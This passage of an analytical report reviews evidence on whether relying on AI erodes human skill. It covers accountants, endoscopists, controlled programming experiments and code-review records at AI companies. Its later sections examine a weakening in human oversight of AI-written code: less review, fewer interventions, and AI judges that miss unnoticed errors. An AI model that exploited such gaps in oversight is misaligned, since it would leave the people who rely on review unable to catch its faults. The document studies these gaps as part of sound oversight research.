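
When the company planned the change, the accountants could not say which features they needed, because they did not know everything the old program did. The planners left out the function that allocated the differences between the two sets of figures, which they took for a "luxury feature". Months later the balance sheet did not add up, and it turned out that nobody had made these allocations for two years.

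The accountants recovered by studying the regulations and writing manuals for one another. They copied the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet and checked their new calculations against the results stored in the old program. The company sent them on courses and, for the hardest cases, paid the old program's maker for advice. Their manager disliked the change but admitted that people now understood their work better and would be more likely to spot a wrong number.

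This story rests on very few people. The researchers carried out 18 interviews, but only three interviewees, two accountants and their manager, had used both systems. One accountant had known how to do the calculations and lost the skill, while the other joined after the program arrived and had never learned them. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a group of accountants who had forgotten how to do routine tasks, without distinguishing the one who lost the skill from the one who never had it.

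Nobody tested the accountants' skills, so the evidence is what they remembered and told the researchers. Some of the disruption would have happened even to fully skilled people, because the company had suddenly given the accountants far more manual work. The length of exposure is also uncertain. The 2018 paper gives more than a decade, while *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a longer account of the same case, gives seven years.

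The later paper, based on 25 interviews that include follow-ups in 2020, describes how the decline sustains itself. People who rely on a program become complacent and stop checking its results or keeping up with the rules behind it. Their skill falls, which gives them more reason to rely on the program. Managers may not notice for years, since the work gets done. One case can't prove that this cycle is common, but the missing allocations show how it can stay hidden. The accountants did not know that the task existed, so taking more care with their own part would not have revealed the gap.

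### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The accounting program followed fixed rules, but some colonoscopy tools use AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can analyze the video as the doctor works and mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers and deaths.

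Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such a system. According to Scientific American, each had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, and the system was available only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

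The cause is still uncertain, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes between the two periods. According to the review, possible alternative causes include seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients.

The mix of patients matters because some groups have far more growths to find. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors in Norway found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56% of patients under surveillance after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of patients who came because of symptoms. At those rates, the overall figure would fall by six points with no change in anyone's skill if a little over a fifth of all patients shifted from the surveillance group to the symptoms group, but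 that would be a very large shift in three months. The Polish decline also persisted after statistical adjustment for other factors, with the odds of finding an adenoma at 0.69 times their earlier level. Patient mix is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall, though it may explain some of it.

A better design would introduce the system first at randomly chosen centres and compare them with centres still waiting for it. Season and longer-term trends would then affect both groups alike.

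Even that design would not show whether the doctors lost skill or tried less hard. Scientific American quotes the Polish researchers as suggesting that exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. A doctor used to seeing a marker on the screen may search less actively without one. This is still bad for the patient, but the remedy would probably differ from the one for lost skill. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to remove the AI completely and see how quickly detection recovered.

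In the Norwegian trial, thirteen endoscopists carried out 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
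| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Six of the 13 doctors got worse between the first phase and the last, five improved and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what would be expected by chance.

This result is not a failed replication of the Polish one, because the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be real but fade once doctors stop using AI. Yuichi Mori co-authored both studies, so they do not come from opposing research groups.

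The Norwegian trial is also weaker evidence of safety than its size suggests. It too is a before-and-after comparison, with no group that never used AI. The inexperienced doctors could have improved regardless of AI in the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Their confidence interval allows for a lasting fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

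Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who already found many adenomas even improved faster. The study was long enough that ordinary learning could account for this.

Beginners may fare better. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI later performed better than conventionally trained ones. But they compared only six endoscopists, so a couple of talented trainees in one group could have produced the difference. Together, the medical studies provide some evidence that AI lowers experts' unaided performance while they use it regularly, but little evidence that the decline lasts.

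### What carries over to AI development

The split between hand control and navigation probably carries over to AI developers, who do almost no work that resembles hand control. Their nearest equivalent is fluency in a programming language, and even that is largely a matter of memory. Tracking the state of a training run, or working out why a result looks suspicious, is much more like what the pilots struggled with. After a year of delegating to AI, an engineer may therefore still write a correct loop but be slow to find out why a run failed. No study in this section tested that directly.

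AI-assisted colonoscopy automates less of the work than coding agents do. The doctor still steers the camera and looks at every part of the bowel, and so still gets a good deal of practice. An engineer who asks an agent for a finished program may not look at most of it. The effect on developers could therefore be larger than the effect measured in the clinical studies.

The accounting case suggests that a tool does more damage to skill as it becomes more reliable. The old program almost never failed, so the accountants had no reason to learn how it worked. Coding agents still make plenty of mistakes, and engineers who correct them get practice in reading and debugging. That practice will shrink as agents improve. The loss might do no harm by itself, as with compilers, but programmers have never had to stop using compilers. A company that suspended a coding agent after finding a dangerous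 fault in it would be in the accountants' position.

AI developers might find it harder to recover their skills than the accountants did. The accountants were relearning a fixed set of tax rules, could check their work against the old program's results, and could hire outsiders who knew the subject better. Developers who returned to working by hand after two years would face a codebase that had changed completely. If agents had written most of it, there might be no outside expert to hire. Unlike pilots, though, developers could usually stop the work while they learned.

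Aviation and medicine also have ways of noticing a decline in skill that AI companies lack. Airline pilots must pass regular simulator checks. Norwegian endoscopists report their results to a national registry, and a falling detection rate can indicate a decline in skill because the share of patients with polyps changes slowly. The number of bugs found in code review is harder to interpret because the agents writing the code change every few months. If reviewers at an AI company found a fifth fewer bugs next year, the agents might be making fewer mistakes, or the reviewers might be missing more.

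## Controlled experiments with programmers

In a controlled experiment, everyone gets the same task and a final test without AI, so researchers can tell whether the code has improved or the reviewers have got worse, which they can't do from code review figures. Several teams ran such experiments with programmers in 2026, mostly in short sessions.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe the best known of these experiments, which they ran at Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers through a crowd-work platform and paid them $150 each. All had used Python at least weekly for more than a year, but none had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program can work on other tasks while it waits, for example, for a server to reply.

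Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 26 people to each of two groups. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One was a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. The other fetched records and had to handle missing ones. Both groups had instructions and could search the web, but one also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and Trio's main concepts. They knew that a quiz was coming, but the researchers had also told them to work as fast as they could.

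The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the hand-coding group averaged 67%. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen hand-coder would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one experiment in a hundred (p = 0.010).

The AI group took about 23 minutes and the hand-coders about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). However, every AI user finished both programs, while four hand-coders ran out of time on the second.

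The gap was widest on the debugging questions, probably because the hand-coders had more to debug. The median hand-coder ran into three errors, and the median AI user ran into one. The hand-coders also met far more errors caused by misunderstanding Trio. For example, a programmer who leaves out "await" before certain functions gets a warning, and the function never runs. To find out why, the programmer has to learn how Trio handles such functions, which the quiz covered. This pattern fits research on learning from corrected errors. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned to break down the results by question type, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

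### Reading the result correctly

Anthropic reports in its summary that the AI group scored 17% lower, but the difference is 17 percentage points (50 versus 67). In relative terms, the AI group scored about a quarter lower.

The gap may also be slightly smaller than 17 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin also report it as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15.4%. They posted a second version on 1 February 2026, but the only changes they list are corrections to a table of participants' backgrounds and to a link. Anthropic's description of its chart puts the hand-coders at about 65%, which fits the smaller gap better. The discrepancy matters little compared with the uncertainty from having 26 people in each group. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 30 percentage points.

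Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less, though Anthropic also calls them "mostly junior" and *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, repeats the description. The hand-coders scored higher on average at every level of experience, so even experienced programmers tended to learn less about a new tool when they used AI. This makes the result more relevant to AI developers, who must keep learning new tools.

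The experiment measured skill formation and can't show skill decay, because nobody in it knew Trio beforehand and they took the quiz minutes after the task. Concluding that the AI users lost a skill is therefore a more serious mistake. InfoQ (2026) quotes a reader who described the trade as "eroding competency", and Shen and Tamkin themselves use the word "erosion" in their discussion. A low score also doesn't mean that a programmer will never learn Trio. Someone who missed a concept in half an hour could learn it on the next project, unless an assistant writes that code too.

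The experiment almost failed because participants cheated. In the first pilot study of 39 people, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot of 107 people, about 25% of that group used AI despite explicit warnings, and participants also used it on the quiz. Cheating makes the two groups more alike, which can hide a real effect. Shen and Tamkin moved to another platform, where screen recordings confirmed that nobody cheated in two further pilots of 20 people each. They also recorded screens in the main study. Remote experiments without such checks deserve some suspicion, particularly when they find no difference.

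### Six ways of using the assistant

Participants in the AI group, which averaged 50%, worked very differently from one another. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
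| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged about 69%, about the same as those who coded by hand. The 12 who left most of the thinking to the assistant averaged about 33%. These averages don't establish that AI is harmless to people who keep asking questions.

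That conclusion goes too far, because the participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have already known more about asynchronous programming, or been more curious, and might have scored 85% without AI. The four who kept asking for fixes may have been struggling anyway. The groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. Shen and Tamkin also sorted the patterns into good and bad by quiz score, which guarantees some difference in scores. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the analysis does not establish a causal link between how people used AI and how much they learned.

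To show that the way people use AI affects how much they learn, researchers have to assign how each person uses it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of randomized trials, describes a trial that did this with 95 undergraduates. The students reviewed construction engineering with lecture slides, with AI, or with AI and a framework for structuring their prompts. On a test without AI, the group with the framework scored 0.86 standard deviations above the slides group, while the group that used AI without guidance scored only 0.09 above it. The subject wasn't programming, and each group had only about 30 people, but the trial is better evidence of an effect than the six patterns.

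### From chat assistants to agents

Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions, rereading the instructions as they did, which probably taught them something. Using an agent takes much less of this work. Only 16 of the 25 AI users whose screens they could review had the assistant write any code. If all 25 had left the coding to the assistant, as people normally do with an agent, the average might have been lower.

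In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) compared a coding agent with a chatbot. They gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the student's files or a chatbot that could not see the student's code and offered only general snippets of up to five lines. Both ran on GPT-4.1. The students did not know that they would later be asked questions about their own code.

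The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they understood their code much less well. They scored more than 0.8 standard deviations below the chatbot users (p < 0.002) on twelve questions about their code, such as which functions it contained, what a given piece was for, and what would happen if it changed.

Students who knew more about web programming at the start understood their code better, whether they used a chatbot or an agent. Among chatbot users, they also submitted more accurate pages. Novices who used the agent submitted pages as accurate as those of the experts, so an employer could not have told from the finished work which agent users understood it.

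Balepur and colleagues then had everyone add features to their own page with only the limited chatbot to help. The agent users did slightly better, which seems to contradict the other result. The researchers explain that the agent users started from better code, which made up for understanding it less. When they adjusted statistically for the quality of the first page, the chatbot users did better.

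This adjustment is open to question because the agent itself improved the first page. Chatbot users who produced an equally good page did so largely by themselves, so they may have been unusually able or determined. The researchers also adjusted for the background quiz, but that removes only part of this difference. The unadjusted result is safer to rely on, and it shows no disadvantage in the practical task.

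Careful review seemed to help a little. The seven agent users who approved changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, which was still below the average for chatbot users. The six who accepted changes by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. Both groups were small, and the careful reviewers had known more to begin with.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of moving from an ordinary chat assistant to an agent, because its chatbot was deliberately weak. Shen and Tamkin's assistant, by contrast, would write the whole program if asked. This experiment is closer to a comparison of having code written for you with writing most of it yourself. The questions also measured knowledge of one particular program, and a student who can't remember it may still be able to write another.

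### Finding errors in one's own code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how well people find mistakes in code, as developers must when they check an agent's work. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional programmers. Each wrote one short piece of code by hand and another with a chat assistant, and read a description of a third task without solving it. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces and in a ready-made solution to the third task, for example by turning a plus into a minus or reversing a condition. Each participant searched all three for errors, without AI. Because every participant was tested on all three kinds of code, differences in ability largely cancel out.

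| Code | Errors found | Average time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 37 seconds |
| Written with the assistant | 80.0% | 60 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds |

People therefore understood hand-written code of their own better than code they had written with AI assistance, and understood the assisted code better than a stranger's. The first difference is less certain (p = 0.043). Memory explains some of it, since participants said they remembered the original text for 59% of the errors they found in hand-written code and 34% in assisted code. That advantage would presumably fade as they forgot the hand-written code too.

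However, the assistant saved about ten minutes of programming per task, and searching the code for errors afterwards took only half a minute longer. On these figures, anyone who cared only about time would use the assistant and accept missing a few more errors. But each task was a single method, a few lines long. Three participants who had noticed little or no difference expected a bigger one with larger programs, which the experiment didn't test.

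The code that participants had never seen may be the closest comparison to what AI developers review. Someone who works on one method with a chat assistant sees all of the code and usually runs it several times, but an engineer whose agent changed forty files overnight may not have read most of them. Participants missed a third of the errors in the unfamiliar code, even though it was short and they knew it contained errors.

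*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT (2026)* reports a similar gap in what people remember. Of 55 students, the 29 who used ChatGPT wrote better code than the others (89% against 69%) but scored lower on a quiz straight afterwards (41% against 53%). They still scored lower than the others on a later quiz, and by then 41% of them could not recall a single line of their program, against 4% of the others.

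People may remember more if they know that they'll have to. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, with 172 people each, in which people who handed over part of a task to a tool did worse on a surprise memory test. When people knew about the test but had to use the tool anyway, the harm almost disappeared. Neither Oertel's participants nor Balepur's expected questions about their code. Engineers who know they will have to repair a training program have more reason to study it, so Oertel's and Balepur's experiments may overstate the loss for those engineers.

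### Experiments that found no harm

Results vary across experiments. An overview of such studies in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an AI assistant raised scores on tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant for explanations kept their gains, while those who had it generate text lost theirs, though participants had again chosen for themselves how to use it. The overview also describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 people, in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what the writers learned.

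Oertel and colleagues mention two small programming studies that found no clear harm. Qiao and colleagues had 15 people work on an existing codebase with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and found that they performed better but didn't understand the code any better. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension among 21 people with and without AI, although those who let the AI lead struggled once they had to work without it. Studies this small would miss all but very large effects. If AI did as much harm as in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, a comparison of two groups of ten would usually miss it.

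Contractor and Reyes' result is harder to dismiss, because their experiment was four times as large as Shen and Tamkin's and was supervised to prevent cheating. The two results are compatible if AI explanations help people learn and AI solutions take the place of learning. A study would then find a benefit on average if participants mainly asked for explanations, and harm if they mainly asked for finished work. Coding agents produce finished work by default, so the results showing harm are probably the better guide to their effects. But no experiment has yet randomly assigned some programmers to question an agent about its code and others to simply accept it.

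### After the AI is gone

These experiments need a test without AI to measure programmers' own skills, but not every study includes one. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which combines programming studies, records whether learners in each study could use AI during the final test. If they could, a good score may reflect the tool's ability rather than the learner's.

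Researchers outside programming have looked more closely at what happens when people lose access to AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance (2026)*, 585 people solved fraction problems, some of them with AI at first. On the last few problems, which everyone did without AI, those who had used it solved 71% and the others 77%, a small difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Those who had used AI also skipped more problems, though this could have been chance. All participants had solved at least one fraction problem in a test beforehand and can hardly have forgotten how within one session. More likely, those who had used AI put in less effort, which is also one explanation for the Polish endoscopists' lower detection rate.

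*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development (2026)* randomly varied the price of AI help for people solving logic puzzles. A high price discourages use whatever a person's ability, so this design avoids the problem that people choose how much to use AI. Between a first and a last test without AI, people with no access to it improved by 1.95 points, those offered it at a high price by 1.66, and those offered it at a low price by 1.32. We would expect this order if AI hindered learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the no-access and low-price groups reached only p < 0.10 on a one-sided significance test.

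Wiles and colleagues compared AI to an "exoskeleton" in a study of management consultants without technical training. According to Shen and Tamkin, the consultants could do data science tasks with AI but not after they lost access to it. They had never had the skill and didn't acquire it while using AI, although the result is sometimes taken as evidence of deskilling. Failing to acquire a skill is a milder problem than losing one, unless their employer assumed they had it.

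The longest gap before a test was 45 days, in an experiment by Barcaui with 120 people, described in the same overview as Contractor and Reyes. On a surprise test, those who had studied with a chatbot scored eleven percentage points below those who had studied conventionally. The experiment shows that a learning deficit can last for weeks, but it still concerns skill formation, since everyone was learning new material.

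*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarizes another study, by Rani and colleagues, in which people used AI in sessions over four weeks. They did better while they had it, but their accuracy before each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items just after using it fell from week to week. The decline might be an early sign of growing dependence, or people may have become bored. The paper also mentions a study by Karny and colleagues that found neither a loss of skill nor lasting learning after AI help. The paper concludes that the current experiments do not by themselves establish durable skill loss.

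### Speed and self-knowledge

A 2025 METR trial tested developers' speed rather than their skill, but it also showed how well they judged their own speed. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. According to *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards thought it had made them 20% faster. The tasks actually took them 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

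That slowdown is out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the real gain is probably larger, because the developers who expected AI to help most refused to take part or withheld the tasks they thought it would speed up most. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

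This reluctance makes lost skill hard to measure, because the people who rely most on AI are the least likely to join an experiment that takes it away. The reluctance isn't itself evidence of lost skill. Developers may prefer to use AI even if they can still work without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

People in these experiments judged their own understanding fairly well, even though developers can be very wrong about their speed. Shen and Tamkin's AI users reported learning less than the hand-coders, and they had learned less. The agent users in Balepur's experiment knew that they understood their code less well, though they still preferred the agent. In Oertel's experiment, people who rated their understanding higher also found errors faster. These results only partly fit the warning from memory research that learners mistake good performance for learning.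 Many programmers seem to notice that they have understood less, and accept it because the work gets done.

### AI researchers and losses over months

None of these experiments tested AI researchers on AI research. Some of the students in Balepur's study were working towards doctorates in computer science, but they were building a game. Participants did not have to choose an experiment, judge whether a small gain would hold up in a larger model, or work out why a training run had failed. The evidence therefore covers reading and debugging code, and to a small extent writing it, but not system design, experimental design or research judgement.

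None of these studies measured skill decay over months. The programming meta-analysis includes courses of ten weeks or more, but it measures students' learning rather than skill loss in experienced people. METR's trials lasted longer than an afternoon, but each developer switched between tasks with and without AI, and so kept practising without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier (2026)* looked for workplace evidence that people lose skills to AI and found one disputed observational study, the Polish colonoscopy study. Its only other evidence was the parallel with aviation and some small or correlational findings.

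It would be hard to arrange an experiment that tests experienced developers before and after months of delegating work to AI and compares them with colleagues who code by hand. METR has considered assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, but expects this to make recruitment even harder. The developers most willing to spend six months without AI would probably be those who had never used it much. An AI company could assign its own staff, but half of them would work more slowly for as long as the experiment lasted.

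## What work records and hiring figures show

Few developers would volunteer to give up AI for months, but AI companies already hold detailed records of how their staff work with it. Coding tools log every session, and code repositories keep every change and reviewers' comments. These records cover real work over long periods, which the experiments did not. However, they show how much practice engineers get rather than how skilled they are. An engineer who reviewed forty changes in March and ten in April got less practice in April, but may have reviewed those ten just as well.

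### Fewer turns and longer runs

Anthropic (2025) analyzed 200,000 transcripts, from February and August 2025, of its staff using Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each transcript contains what the person typed and what the agent did in response.

| Average per transcript, or share of transcripts | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from the person ("human turns") | 6.2 | 4.1 |
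| Longest run of agent actions without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Difficulty of the task, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Building new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Designing or planning code | 1.0% | 9.9% |

An action is a step such as editing a file or running a command. Tasks at the February level of difficulty included fixing an error in loading a Python module, while those at the August level included building a caching system, which stores data for a program to reuse. Someone who builds a caching system by hand has to decide what to store, how long to keep it, and what happens when it goes out of date. A person who sends an agent four messages probably makes only some of those decisions.

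Fewer messages per session may not mean less practice overall. If staff ran over 50% more sessions in August than in February, they sent more messages in total. The data don't show whether they did, because Anthropic's sampling only allows it to compare proportions between the two months. A count of messages also treats "yes, go on" the same as a paragraph explaining why the agent's design will fail.

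METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) describes another difficulty, which is that when an agent starts other agents, the messages it sends them can look as if a person typed them. METR checked 100 messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes, so the problem was probably small in its data. Anthropic's staff were presumably running more agents by August, so if the problem affected Anthropic's count, human messages fell by more than the table shows.

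The growth in design work is the most interesting change because design is a skill developers were expected to keep. Engineers may have started letting the agent design their systems. They may also have started discussing their own designs with it, which is decent practice. Anthropic cautions that the shift could reflect changes in how teams use the tool.

A later Anthropic analysis of Claude Code sessions comes closer to separating these possibilities. An automated classifier attributed each decision in a session to either the user or Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. So they still get a lot of practice at deciding what to build, but much less at working out how to build it. This result does not confirm the earlier model with invented numbers, in which a beginner who did 20% of the work by hand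 never became good enough to review an agent's work, because the 20% here is a share of decisions within a session, not of anyone's working life.

### Corrections and detours

Anthropic also reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, even on the most open-ended tasks. The company treats this as evidence that Claude's code works. Better code is probably the main reason, given how much the models have improved, but the rate would also fall if staff were missing more mistakes.

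The company's measure of success has the same weakness. A session counts as successful if a Claude judge finds that the agent clearly did the task without needing corrections, so a session with an error that neither the user nor the judge notices still counts as a success. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call the rate of intervention the closest thing to a measure of staff understanding that AI companies publish. They add that this rate doesn't distinguish people who understand the code from people who only see that it failed and ask for another attempt.

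Anthropic's test of 129 research decisions also doesn't show whether researchers' judgement is declining. The models' win rate rose from 51% to 64%, but every model was compared with the same human choices, so the rise reflects only improvement in the models. Those choices all came from sessions between January and March 2026 in which the researcher had gone astray. To measure a decline, Anthropic would have to count how often its researchers take detours in a random sample of sessions, and repeat the count each year. Even then, the researchers were working with Claude, so some of the detours may have started with a suggestion from Claude that they accepted.

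### Review comments in open-source AI projects

Many engineers still practice reading code by reviewing other people's. AI companies don't publish their reviews, but open-source projects do. A developer proposes a change as a "pull request", and others can comment on particular lines before somebody merges it into the codebase.

Bodkin and colleagues collected pull requests from 2,135 public repositories of 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted human comments per thousand lines of changed code in merged pull requests that someone other than the author had reviewed. To limit the effect of a few extreme cases, they counted at most 20 comments per reviewer and 20,000 lines per pull request. They separately analyzed accounts that merged 300 or more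 pull requests in a quarter.

Reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines in early 2024. In June 2026 they left 1.44 on pull requests with traces of AI use and 1.82 on the others. Bodkin and colleagues see the decline as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

The ratio can fall because reviewers write fewer comments or because there is more code. The paper's monthly totals can be used to separate the two causes, and the first two rows below are calculated from those totals.

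| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Comments per pull request fell by about a quarter, much less than the headline drop of more than half. Most of the headline drop comes from longer pull requests. The amount of code in reviewed pull requests grew almost fivefold, while the total number of comments per month roughly doubled, although there are probably also more reviewers.

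Whether the extra code needed more review comments depends on what kind of code it was. A reviewer can reasonably skim 400 lines of repetitive tests, and the line count also includes program-generated files. But if the added lines are as intricate as the old ones, reviewers are examining them much less closely.

The share of pull requests that got any human review hardly changed. It stayed at about 80% for pull requests with no sign of AI. For AI-assisted pull requests it was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. A few very busy projects therefore seem to account for most of the gap.

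The figures for high-volume accounts look worse. The share of their pull requests that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026, while these accounts' share of all merged pull requests tripled to 15%. But in projects that were active throughout, people reviewed 44% of these accounts' pull requests in June 2026, so much of the decline comes from projects that were not in the earlier data. Bodkin and colleagues also did not check whether AI wrote these accounts' code.

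The result has other limits. Many AI tools leave no trace, so the "no AI detected" column must include a good deal of AI-written code, which may be why the two columns look so similar. There are no data for the eighteen months between April 2024 and September 2025, so the decline may have begun before agents became common. Automated reviewers may also have taken over the small corrections that people used to write. Bodkin and colleagues use the result to argue for comprehension audits, which they proposed, so they have some reason to favor the gloomier reading. To their credit, they published the tables readers need to question it.

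Studies of open-source projects in general report far less review. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. The paper notes that a maintainer can read code without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Many public projects have only one or two active maintainers, which probably explains some of the difference from the large organizations in Bodkin's data.

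*On Autopilot?* also found that when people used AI, projects approved the work of contributors with little ownership of the code, such as newcomers, faster and with less scrutiny than the work of core members. The reverse was true of code written without AI. Newcomers learn a lot from experienced developers' objections to their code, so AI may be depriving them of feedback as well as practice. Reviewers may have objected less because the code looked good, but a beginner who submitted it would still have learned little about why it was good.

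### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at this company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company isn't an AI lab, though its products include AI features. Its logs recorded who used AI tools and how much, so the researchers didn't have to infer AI use from traces in the code.

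The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase AI caused, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

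By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code, so its developers were getting little practice at writing code by hand. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
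| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. A reviewer who did so might have read every line and found nothing wrong, or only glanced at the title, and we can't tell which from the records.

On these figures, the number of pull requests reviewed by people more than doubled, but the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold, so the share that people reviewed fell sharply. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment about doubled. If written comments are a sign of careful reading, the typical reviewer still got about as much practice at it. The fall in the share of code reviewed by people is a problem for oversight even if every reviewer is as good as before.

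Three commented reviews a month is still not much practice and may not be enough by itself. Years of writing code had taught reviewers at this company where mistakes are easy to miss. The records don't show whether three reviews a month would maintain that knowledge, or whether a newcomer could acquire it that way.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that their measures don't capture outages or code that is hard to maintain. Both measures would also look better if developers were getting worse at spotting faults.

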